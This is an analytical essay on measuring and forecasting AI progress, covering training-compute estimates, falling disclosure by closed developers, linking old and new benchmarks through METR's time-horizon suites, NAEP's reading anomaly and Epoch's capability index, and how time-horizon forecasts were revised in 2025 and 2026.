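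The definition of training compute is mostly stable. Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips can do the former much faster. Post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text, is a more serious difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, so leaving out post-training changed the total by 1%. But by one estimate, post-training compute for reasoning models was growing tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would match pre-training within eight months. One page of Epoch AI's documentation defines the total as pre-training plus fine-tuning, while another assigns fine-tuning to a separate column. It is also unclear whether the total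 should include a larger model's training if that model generated data for a smaller one.

The information that both methods need is getting scarcer. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its 2026 AI Index, reports that developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can't count a model's training operations without its parameter count and dataset size, and if they use the hardware method instead, they have to guess the training duration. Stanford University (2025) describes the whole industry as systemically opaque about training compute. The average score on its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The index covers much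 more than compute, so the fall doesn't show how many compute estimates can no longer be made.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, counted them for a selection of 62 AI systems, using public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and 27 were closed. Every open-weight system had a compute estimate. Among the closed systems 19 of 27 had none, including every closed release of 2026 in the selection. The time horizons were all on the other side of the divide:

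| | Compute estimate only | METR horizon only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed systems | 1 | 19 | 7 |
| Open-weight systems | 35 | 0 | 0 |

No system in the selection lacks both figures, but only seven have both. The sample is not a census. Costa chose systems partly for the records that an analysis of compute and capability would need, and lists four known releases that the selection leaves out, so 19 of 27 is not an estimate for the industry as a whole. The complete absence of compute figures for the closed 2026 releases is still hard to put down to the selection, given what the Stanford reports found. (Costa also examined how well old and new tests link, and how much of the evidence comes from METR alone.)

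### Why the missing figures bias the trend

The systems without compute figures aren't a random sample. They are mostly the leading closed ones, and their figures have gone missing recently.

Suppose the leading developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, and that it publishes its figures at first but has stopped two years later. By then, the largest model with a known figure used a third of the leader's compute. The record would show growth by a factor of 25/3 over the two years, or 2.9 times a year instead of 5, and a forecaster would see a sharp slowdown that never happened. Over six years, the same threefold gap would lower the apparent rate only to 4.2 times a year, so the error is largest in estimates of recent growth. The bias comes from the change in disclosure, because the slope would have been right if the known models had always used a third of the leader's compute.

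The bias could also run in the opposite direction, since a company may be more willing to discuss an unusually large run than an ordinary one. Collecting data on more open-weight models would make the estimate for those models more precise, but it wouldn't settle which bias is larger.

Epoch AI has a third method for models it knows very little about. It fits curves relating benchmark scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses those curves to estimate the unknown model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI used this method for several models in its list of the largest, because their developers had given too little information. The method assumes that the unknown model turns compute into scores about as efficiently as the known ones. If a closed developer has more efficient methods, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI warns users to exclude these estimates from any analysis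 of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because they already assume such a relationship.

### Chips, data centers and spending

Outsiders can still observe much of the industry behind the training runs. Chip makers report sales, data centers are visible in satellite images, and publicly traded companies have to publish accounts. These sources put limits on how much compute developers could have used in total, but they don't show how much went into any one model.

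According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Someone who used that rate in place of the training trend would expect a sixfold increase over two years instead of 25-fold. One reason for the difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world overall, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Chip sales are more useful for judging whether the training trend can last. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and supply grows 2.5-fold, and runs don't get longer, the share of new chips that a single run needs doubles every year, which can't continue indefinitely unless supply speeds up.

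Figures for individual developers are closer to what a forecaster wants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. Of the five developers covered, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over time. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else.

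Even an exact figure for a developer's computing capacity would not be enough to determine how much compute it used to train one model. OpenAI used about half its 2025 compute to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a developer's capacity quadruples while the share used for final runs falls from a fifth to a tenth, the compute for those runs only doubles. Direct evidence on these shares is rare. Epoch AI could compare research compute with final runs at only three companies, two of which, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong.

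Outsiders can use a data center's capacity to estimate how much training was possible, but not how much took place. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a monthly figure, but its calculation doesn't show whether a company did twenty such runs, one twenty times as large, or none. Spending figures have the same limitation, and the amount of computing they represent also depends on prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at 4 times a year. AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, so if rental prices fell to match, the computing bought with that spending would grow nearly 6 times a year.

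### Can compute bridge a gap in capability data?

In 2024 Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. In the RAND report on forecasting, Sarma and colleagues also count compute trends among the inputs with predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. If more compute reliably produced a more capable model, forecasters could use training compute to estimate the time horizons of models that METR didn't measure.

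GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, even though OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute. A forecast based on compute alone would have wrongly predicted a decline in capability. Epoch AI attributes the result to new post-training methods that could deliver the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, and says OpenAI had neither the time nor the spare compute to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

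In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. At the published growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs would have grown more than 50-fold in that time. On METR's chart, the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3 hours for GPT-5. The models with the most compute were often not the most capable, so the published rate could be accurate and still describe the wrong models for forecasting capabilities.

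To bridge a gap with compute data, a forecaster therefore also has to estimate how quickly efficiency improves, meaning how much less training compute a given capability needs each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, offers a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, compute would have grown 2.4-fold during the 196 days without a reliable horizon in 2026. Across the 80% interval, efficiency gains would have multiplied this by 1.4 to 8.2, for a total between 3.4 and 19. Converting that total into hours of human work requires another rate, which only seven systems in Costa's sample could be used to estimate.

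Published estimates of efficiency disagree widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line for each level of capability through the models that reached it with the least compute so far. A weighted average of the slopes gives the 60 in the title. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model of similar ability looks like a huge advance. The newsletter essay includes an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would be an improvement of $5^{12}$, or 244 million times.

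There may not even be a single rate to find. The same essay describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times less at $3\times10^{16}$. If gains depend on scale like this, the efficiency rate changes whenever developers change the size of their runs. (The experiments were tiny by current standards, and applying them to frontier models means extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude.)

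Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when people use it. Reasoning models do more of this computation per answer, and as Costa notes, allowing more of it can raise a score even if the model hasn't changed. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. If an answer becomes ten times cheaper, a developer can use ten times as much computation on a hard task for the same money.

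A more serious problem with using compute to fill a gap in capability readings is that researchers estimate efficiency from models whose compute and capability are both known. Without new capability readings, they can't update the estimate and have to assume that efficiency kept improving at its earlier pace. That is much the same as assuming the old horizon trend continued, with an extra source of error. Compute is more useful as a warning. A sudden tenfold jump in the largest training runs would be a good reason to distrust an extrapolated horizon, though a forecaster could miss a jump like GPT-5's entirely.

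Some of the missing overlap would be easy to create. Running METR's tasks on the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample would raise the number of systems with figures for both compute and time horizon from seven to 42. An evaluator could do this next year as well as now, because people have already downloaded the weights. Costa lists repeated tests of a fixed panel of open-weight models among the designs that forecasting needs. Such tests would show how the relation between compute and time horizons changes over time. Applying the result to closed models would still require assuming that their developers' methods improve at a similar pace, and the seven existing pairs are too few to check that assumption.

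## Joining old and new tests on one scale

Statisticians call placing the results of two tests on a common scale "linking". If evaluators could always do this, breaks in a series would do little lasting harm. They could drop a test when money ran short or models became too capable for it, build another one later and join the two records. In theory, a handful of anchors recovers much of the information lost to an unknown offset between the tests. The best evidence on how well linking works in practice comes from American schools, where statisticians have tried since the 1970s to track slow changes in what children know while the tests kept changing.

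### A fall in reading scores that nobody believed

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests large national samples of American pupils. Its reading scores for 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds dropped steeply between 1984 and 1986. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that NAEP's director didn't believe the figures, because everyone would have noticed a real decline of that size. Reading scores for 13-year-olds and results in other subjects looked normal. State officials and the publishers of other tests had seen no similar fall. NAEP's staff even considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the children.

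The test had changed since 1984 in ways that seemed harmless. Questions carried over from 1984 appeared in different places in the booklets, next to different questions. Pupils took the test 22 days earlier in the year and answered more questions about their background. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they couldn't estimate from the existing data how much these changes had affected the scores. They therefore couldn't distinguish a real fall in reading from an effect of the new procedure.

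NAEP therefore ran an experiment. In 1988 it gave the 1984 version to one sample of pupils and the 1986 version to another. If $O$ is the average score on the old version and $N$ the average on the new one, the real change is

$$\text{real change, 1984 to 1986} = (N_{86}-O_{84})-(N_{88}-O_{88})$$

The first bracket is the fall that everyone had seen. The second is the effect of the procedure, because comparable pupils took both versions in the same year and any difference between them must come from the test. (This assumes that the procedure had the same effect in 1988 as in 1986.)

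Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Rothman (1990) reports in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that reading performance slipped only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. Rearranging the test had thus changed the scores of two age groups more than two years of real change did. The report's conclusion, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," has become a proverb among testing specialists, who usually credit it to Albert Beaton.

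Subtracting a single offset may not repair a break. The slight real decline appeared at all three ages, whereas the original results had shown a small improvement among 13-year-olds. So the new procedure seems to have raised scores for that age group and lowered them for the other two, and an offset estimated from one group would have been wrong for the others. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that an expert panel appointed by the Education Department also found a much wider spread between strong and weak pupils in 1986 than in 1984. If the new procedure also caused this, an offset would not have corrected it, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the spread unchanged.

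Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading researcher on the panel, thought the fall was real. She blamed a move away from phonics, which teaches children to read by sounding out letters. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast. The experiment later supported the majority, but in 1990 NAEP's officials still refused to publish the 1986 results because nobody fully understood them. Linking preserved the trend from 1984 to 1988, but without a result for 1986.

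### Running the old test beside the new one

By then NAEP had begun running two tests. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) describes how the Educational Testing Service, a non-profit testing company, took over the programme in 1983 and redesigned it. To keep results comparable with earlier years, the company continued a smaller version of the old test with the old procedures. This became the long-term trend assessment, which goes back to 1971 in reading and 1973 in mathematics. The main test has changed much more, and its present trend lines begin only in 1992 for reading and 1990 for mathematics.

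In 2004 NAEP revised even its long-term test. The new version no longer used an audio tape to pace pupils, dropped "I don't know" as a possible answer and offered help to pupils with disabilities. NAEP gave the old and new versions in the same year, a design its statisticians call a bridge study. The results differed by a few points on a scale where nearly all scores fall between 100 and 400, and NAEP continued both trend lines.

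NAEP's staff also check individual questions, because a question can become easier or harder relative to the rest. In 1994 they found that three of 195 reading questions no longer worked as before, and treated them as new. An evaluator who links two AI suites through shared tasks has the same problem whenever one of those tasks leaks.

NAEP could not always link old tests to new ones. It never managed to connect its first writing test, from 1969–70, to the second in 1984. It stopped the long-term science test after 1999 because much of the content was out of date and nobody knew how to write comparable replacements. Where the main test and the long-term test cover the same years, their trends don't quite match. *Two Watches*, which compares NAEP's trends with those from other testing programmes, notes more generally that two tests can show different trends for the same pupils, subject and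 period.

A bridge study takes less testing than running both tests in full, because the old procedure needs only a small sample. But it can replace an unbroken series only if someone has kept the old test usable, which means storing the questions, keeping them secret and remembering how to administer them. The two versions also have to run side by side at least once.

The long-term test has since lost one of its three age groups. Rounds planned for 2016 slipped to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for budget reasons, although a 2002 law requires the assessment to continue at ages 9, 13 and 17. In February 2025 the Education Department declined to fund the round for 17-year-olds. An email to state officials, quoted by the education blog Curmudgucation (2025), ended all fieldwork on 19 February. A department spokeswoman told The Hill, in *With student scores flailing, DOGE changes to national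 tests raise red flags*, that earlier cancellations had set a precedent. That is true but not reassuring, because 17-year-olds last took the test in 2012. In April the board that sets NAEP's schedule also dropped the round planned for 2029, K-12 Dive reported.

The other two age groups did take the test. NCES's *2025 NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment Results in Reading and Mathematics* (2026) covers 9-year-olds and 13-year-olds, and in at least one of these groups NAEP found no significant difference from the reading score of 1971. That comparison spans 54 years, several redesigns and at least one bridge. A future round for 17-year-olds could still be compared with 2012 if the questions and expertise survive, although nobody can recover scores for the teenagers who turned 17 in between. Such a comparison is less certain than it was, because the administration cut almost all the staff of the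 statistics centre behind NAEP in March 2025, according to Education Week (2025).

AI evaluators can give the same model both the old and new tests, so they don't have to compare different randomly sampled groups, as NAEP does with children. But they have a few dozen models at most, far fewer than the millions of pupils NAEP can draw on.

### METR's bridge between two suites

Even a few models measured on two versions of a test can show how the scales differ. For METR's time-horizon suite, Costa took seven models with a horizon on both version 1.0 and the newer version 1.1, and fitted a line relating the logarithm of the new horizon to the logarithm of the old one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which would not change the doubling time. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old suite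 seems to correspond to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

The same progress therefore looks about a fifth faster on the new suite. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. Dividing that by the slope of 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR measured on the new one, so the stretch accounts for about four-fifths of the apparent speed-up between the two versions. But the slope is uncertain, and its interval gives doubling times from 119 to 162 days. Over two years, that is the difference between growth by a factor of 70 and growth by a factor of 23.

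The slope depends heavily on two anchors, both versions of GPT-4. In January 2026, METR published horizons on both the old and new suites for seven models, and the same fit through those gives a slope of about 1.26, within Costa's interval. The two GPT-4 horizons fell by 35% and 57% on the new suite, while those of the other five models, which are much stronger and date from 2025, rose by between 7% and 55%. Without the two GPT-4s, the slope is 1.03, which is almost no stretch. Costa left out one model at a time and got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, but this always keeps at least one GPT-4 version in the fit, so it can't show how much the slope depends on the two together.

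The stretch may still be real. The five newer models span less than two and a half doublings on the old suite, so the slope through them has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5. The data don't show whether the stretch continues among strong models, where forecasts start.

METR replaced its evaluation software at the same time as its tasks, so it also did something close to a NAEP bridge study. It ran three models on both the old and new tasks using the old software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from about 9 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 56, and o3's rose from 94 to 116. The new tasks therefore stretch the scale, lowering the weakest model's horizon and raising the strongest's, even when the software stays the same.

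Running the old tasks on both the old and new software showed the risk of using a single model to link the two scales. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, although METR found no statistically significant difference in that model's scores across tasks. Linking the scales through this model alone would have lengthened every old horizon by about a third.

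### How many anchors are enough

Comparing seven models on both suites can detect only a large stretch in the scale. Costa calculated that a bridge like METR's has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. METR would need about 31 models measured on both suites to detect a 10% difference with the same reliability. When it released version 1.1, it had estimated new horizons for 14 models in total.

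A stretch of 10% is easy to miss, but it turns a true doubling time of 131 days into an apparent 119. Over two years, the shorter doubling time implies 70-fold growth instead of 48-fold, and a forecaster waiting for six more doublings would expect them ten weeks too early. This error adds to the ordinary uncertainty in the trend.

The figure of 31 assumes that the additional anchors would be as noisy and as widely spread as the first seven. Evaluators could roughly halve the number needed by choosing half the anchors from each end of the score range, but they would then have none in the middle to show whether the relationship is a straight line. Costa recommends panels that cover the whole range and several model families. Different families matter, as age groups did in 1986, because a change of test may help some and hurt others.

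How much a link between two tests seems to stretch scores can depend on the scale as well as the tests. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages the slope was 1.31, so progress would seem almost a third faster on the new test. After conversion to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the slope was 0.98 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.16), close to the slope of 1 expected if the tests differed only by a constant amount. Log-odds are a more natural choice for scores bounded at 0% and 100%, but six models are too few to prove that they are the right scale.

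A second measuring programme would help to distinguish a real change of pace from a stretch in one test suite's scale, but Costa's record of AI progress contains few candidates. Of its 71 quantitative results, excluding release dates and similar entries, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. There are 16 sources in all, but the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 sources of equal size. The 52 METR results also overlap. The record has a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, which would account for all 52, and METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve.

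Readings that share tasks and procedures share errors too. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance of each reading's error is common to all $n$ of them, their average is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent readings. With 52 readings and half of the error variance in common, that is about two. Even if only a tenth is shared, it is between eight and nine.

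A shared error affects growth rates less than levels, unless it stretches the scale. If METR's tasks make progress look 20% too fast, all 52 readings will show the same wrong pace, and a narrow statistical interval around the trend will reflect that agreement. The 73% figure describes the record Costa assembled for a particular purpose, not the whole literature on AI evaluation. It is also not a criticism of METR, whose detailed publications made the audit possible.

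### Chaining 38 benchmarks together

Epoch AI takes a different approach to the same problem. Instead of building a bridge between two versions of one test, its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks that overlap only in part. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

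Here $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty. This is item-response theory applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

An example with invented numbers shows how the chain works. Suppose an old test, test 1, has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Model A scores 73% on it and model B scores 88%, which puts their capabilities at 1 and 2. On a harder test 2, A scores 12% and B scores 50%. B's result means that test 2 has a difficulty of 2, and A's result then gives it a slope of 2. A much newer model that has never taken test 1 scores 88% on test 2, so its capability is 3, on the same scale as every model that took the old test.

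Linking the tests requires two models of different capability that took both, because test 2 has two unknown properties. Errors in those models' scores carry over to the capability estimates for newer models. If A had scored 18% on test 2 instead of 12%, the slope would be about 1.5, and the newest model's capability would come out at 3.3. At the pace the paper estimates, that six-point difference in one weak model's score would have made the frontier look almost seven months more advanced.

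With enough data, such errors partly cancel. Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because those do little to tie the tests together. Release dates play no part in the fit, yet the capabilities of frontier models rise along a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. (The published index uses the same approach with updated data and more convenient units.)

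The paper also converts capability into METR's time horizons. Among models with both measures, the logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability. A gain of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually, doubling it every 4.1 months. This agrees well with METR's own recent estimates, which is some evidence for the result because most of the underlying scores are unrelated to METR's tasks. But the conversion rate comes from METR's data, so a stretch in METR's scale would also affect the converted doubling time. The data linking the two scales are also limited, since 20 of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's horizons.

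### Where the chain is weakest

Little overlap is most harmful at the top of the scale, where the newest benchmarks are so hard that most models score close to zero. Such scores give little information about how far a model's capability is below the benchmark's difficulty. In the equation, a small gain in capability changes the score by $\alpha_b\,p(1-p)$ per unit, where $p$ is the current score. This is $0.25\,\alpha_b$ at a score of 50% and about $0.01\,\alpha_b$ at 1%, or about 25 times less.

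Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When a strong model finally does well on one, the method may overestimate that model's capability until other models' scores fill in the range. A forecaster who extends the trend line from its latest point would start from its least reliable part.

The single scale is also a simplification. Claude models score better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tend to do the reverse. If an evaluator linked an old test to a new programming benchmark mainly through Claude models, the new benchmark would look easier than it is, and other companies' models would seem to have fallen behind. Many of the scores also come from outside Epoch AI, and the software around the model may differ from one of these results to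 the next.

The index still has some use for long-run trends, since the paper's rankings broadly match what people find when they use the models. But these limits make it a poor substitute for missing measurements, because Epoch AI can only link tests that somebody ran, using models that took several of them.

### How anchors disappear

Developers retire old models, so those models can't always be rerun on new tests. METR has version 1.1 results for o1-preview and an early extended-context GPT-4 only because it ran them on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them. It used the old software for those runs, so these two results reflect the new tasks but not the new software, unlike those for the other models that link the two versions.

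Preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would make later runs possible. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That protects against permanent loss, but to retest a model, Anthropic would also have to run it or let someone else do so, with the settings it had when it was on sale. The commitment also doesn't cover periods when a competitor had the leading model. Open-weight models are safer anchors because evaluators can keep and run their own copies.

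Old tasks can also become unreliable once they and their solutions are public, because later models may learn them in training. Suppose an evaluator uses tasks that appear in both an old and a new suite to measure how much stronger the new models are than the old ones. If the new models were trained on the answers, the evaluator will overestimate both the difference and the growth rate.

In the 1970s, NAEP published some of its questions so that the public could see what children had been asked, and it never used those questions again. It released about half after the first rounds in reading and mathematics, and about a third after the second mathematics round. By the early 1980s, the shrinking supply of secret questions from the first rounds was one of the main reasons for a redesign. AI evaluators face the same trade-off between showing tasks and being able to reuse them when outsiders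 ask to see the tasks behind a chart.

Even if an old model is still available, it can't serve as an anchor if it scores zero on the new test. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is clearly the better model. Similarly, the strongest models would all score close to 100% on an old test such as WinoGrande, which checks common-sense reading.

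Two tests can therefore be linked directly only through models that fail some of the old test and pass some of the new one. If two benchmarks each have a slope of 5 on the paper's scale, scores on each rise from 5% to 95% over about 1.2 units of capability, which the frontier crosses in a little over two years. If the new test is more than 1.2 units harder than the old one, no model scores between 5% and 95% on both, so the two can't be linked directly even if every model ever released has been preserved.

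An evaluator can sometimes close such a gap later with a third test of intermediate difficulty. The models used as anchors needn't be old, because developers keep releasing small models well below the frontier, and some of these will score in the right range. Their strengths may differ from those of the large models that were once at that level, so this repair is less reliable than a measurement made at the time, though much better than guessing.

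## What forecasts and safety thresholds have drawn from the series

Forecasters have used METR's time horizons since March 2025, long enough to check some of their predictions against later measurements. AI developers have since begun to write safety rules that depend on measurement series, so a break in a series can change whether a company has to act.

### The seven-month extrapolation

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of AI models was doubling every 207 days, or about seven months. The longest horizon at the time was 56 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Extending the trend by a year, or 1.7 doublings, gives a horizon of about 3 hours in February 2026. METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, is 12 hours.

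The extrapolation was therefore too low by a factor of four. Even the bottom of the wide 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours. Most of the error was in the slope of the extrapolated trend. The change of task suite doesn't explain the error, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same horizon on the old and new tasks.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. A forecast that uses the lower rate while the higher one holds will be too low by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 11 after two.

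A longer series didn't help here, because the fit since 2019 averaged slow early years with fast recent ones. METR's 109-day doubling time for models since 2024 would have given a forecast of about eight and a half hours, well inside the interval for Opus 4.6. That exact figure wasn't available in March 2025, since it includes models from later that year, and a slope fitted to the few models available then would have been much noisier. The readings from before 2024 were still needed to show that the pace had changed.

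The error matters more for distant dates. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa stood by the paper's extrapolation that horizons would reach a working month in 2030. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to a working month in spring 2027.

### A forecast withdrawn within weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra explained a month later in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the best model at the time of the forecast had a horizon of about five hours, and that the long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year pointed to a little less than 20 hours by December. Cotra was unsure whether the faster recent pace was real and so raised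 the median only to 24 hours.

After the result for Opus 4.6 came out in February, Cotra withdrew the forecast ten months before it was due and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

About half of that revision came from a higher starting level and half from a faster growth rate. The original median required two and a quarter doublings in a year. At that pace, 12 hours in February would become roughly 50 hours in December, one doubling above the original forecast. Reaching the revised forecast of 100 hours takes another doubling, which requires faster growth.

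Cotra had other reasons for the change besides the new horizon. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. Cotra also cited one-off demonstrations in which AI agents had written a browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

Later evidence supports the retraction, though it consists of two extrapolations. If the time horizon grew from 12 hours in February at METR's November rate, it would reach about 96 hours by the end of December. The ECI-based estimate that Naam discusses put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. The 50% horizon is always longer than the 80% horizon, so by that estimate, models had already passed Cotra's original median, four months early.

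### What moved the date of the automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

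Kokotajlo and Lifland previously assumed that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now uses 4 months and Lifland uses 4.5. Their reasons include new models that continued the fast trend since 2024, further analysis of older data, and METR's switch to version 1.1 of its suite.

The switch could account for much of the revision. METR's doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth between the two versions, and cutting 5.5 months by a fifth gives 4.4. Costa's comparison of models measured on both suites suggests most of this difference comes from a stretched scale. If so, the forecasters moved their dates partly because the test had changed. That part of the revision may still be justified, but it doesn't reflect how fast AI improved that winter.

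Kokotajlo also changed his estimate of the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need, which no measurement series can determine. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he lowered it from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. On a steady exponential, the faster doubling time would bring a late-2029 date forward by about another year, so the two changes together would produce roughly the shift he reported, although the group's actual model has more inputs.

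The group has also scored *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025, and found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Progress was therefore slower than in the scenario but faster than in the seven-month extrapolation from the same spring. Both used time horizons, but *AI 2027* projected that each doubling would take less time than the one before.

### The shape of the curve

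That expectation has a large effect on the AI Futures Project's current model. Kwa pointed out that a single setting, which determines how much longer or shorter each doubling takes than the last, can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. If the next doubling takes time $D$ and each one after that takes $r$ times as long as the one before, then $k$ doublings take

$$T_k = D\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}$$

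When $r$ is 1, this becomes $kD$, the ordinary exponential. When $r$ is below 1, the total can never exceed $D/(1-r)$, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. Going from 12 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. If the next one takes four months, the wait depends on $r$ as follows:

| Each doubling takes | Months to a one-year horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 20% less time than the last | 16 |
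| 10% less | 22 |
| the same time | 30 |
| 10% more | 41 |

A short series can't determine $r$ well. If 24 monthly readings with the same scatter as before covered six doublings, and each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the pace would be about 0.21 doublings a month in the first year and 0.29 in the second. That difference is only 1.3 standard errors, so the acceleration would usually go undetected even in a series without gaps. Four years of such readings would show the acceleration clearly, at about seven standard errors, as long as no new test had stretched the scale in the meantime.

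This is a good argument for long series, but four years of data would only show that doubling times had been getting shorter, and they might stop shortening the following year. The existing data don't even settle whether the past trend was straight or bent. In an online comment, Korenblit refitted METR's results with a line that bends in early 2024. The bent line received 64% of the weight in a statistical comparison with a straight one, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

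Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted data points left out of the fit. For METR's horizons, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A forecaster with perfect data up to early 2024 would have had little reason to expect the reasoning models' faster trend, because those models didn't exist yet.

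Forecasts that go beyond the data depend on arguments about causes. Cotra suggests that very long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones, so an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make steady progress on projects of any size. In that case, horizons would start to grow faster than exponentially. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers can't keep rapidly increasing the share of their computing budget that goes to reinforcement learning. METR's November doubling time still corresponds to tenfold growth per year. The slowdown may still come, and a line fitted to several years of models would be slow to show it.

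### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers. METR does accept access and free use of their models.

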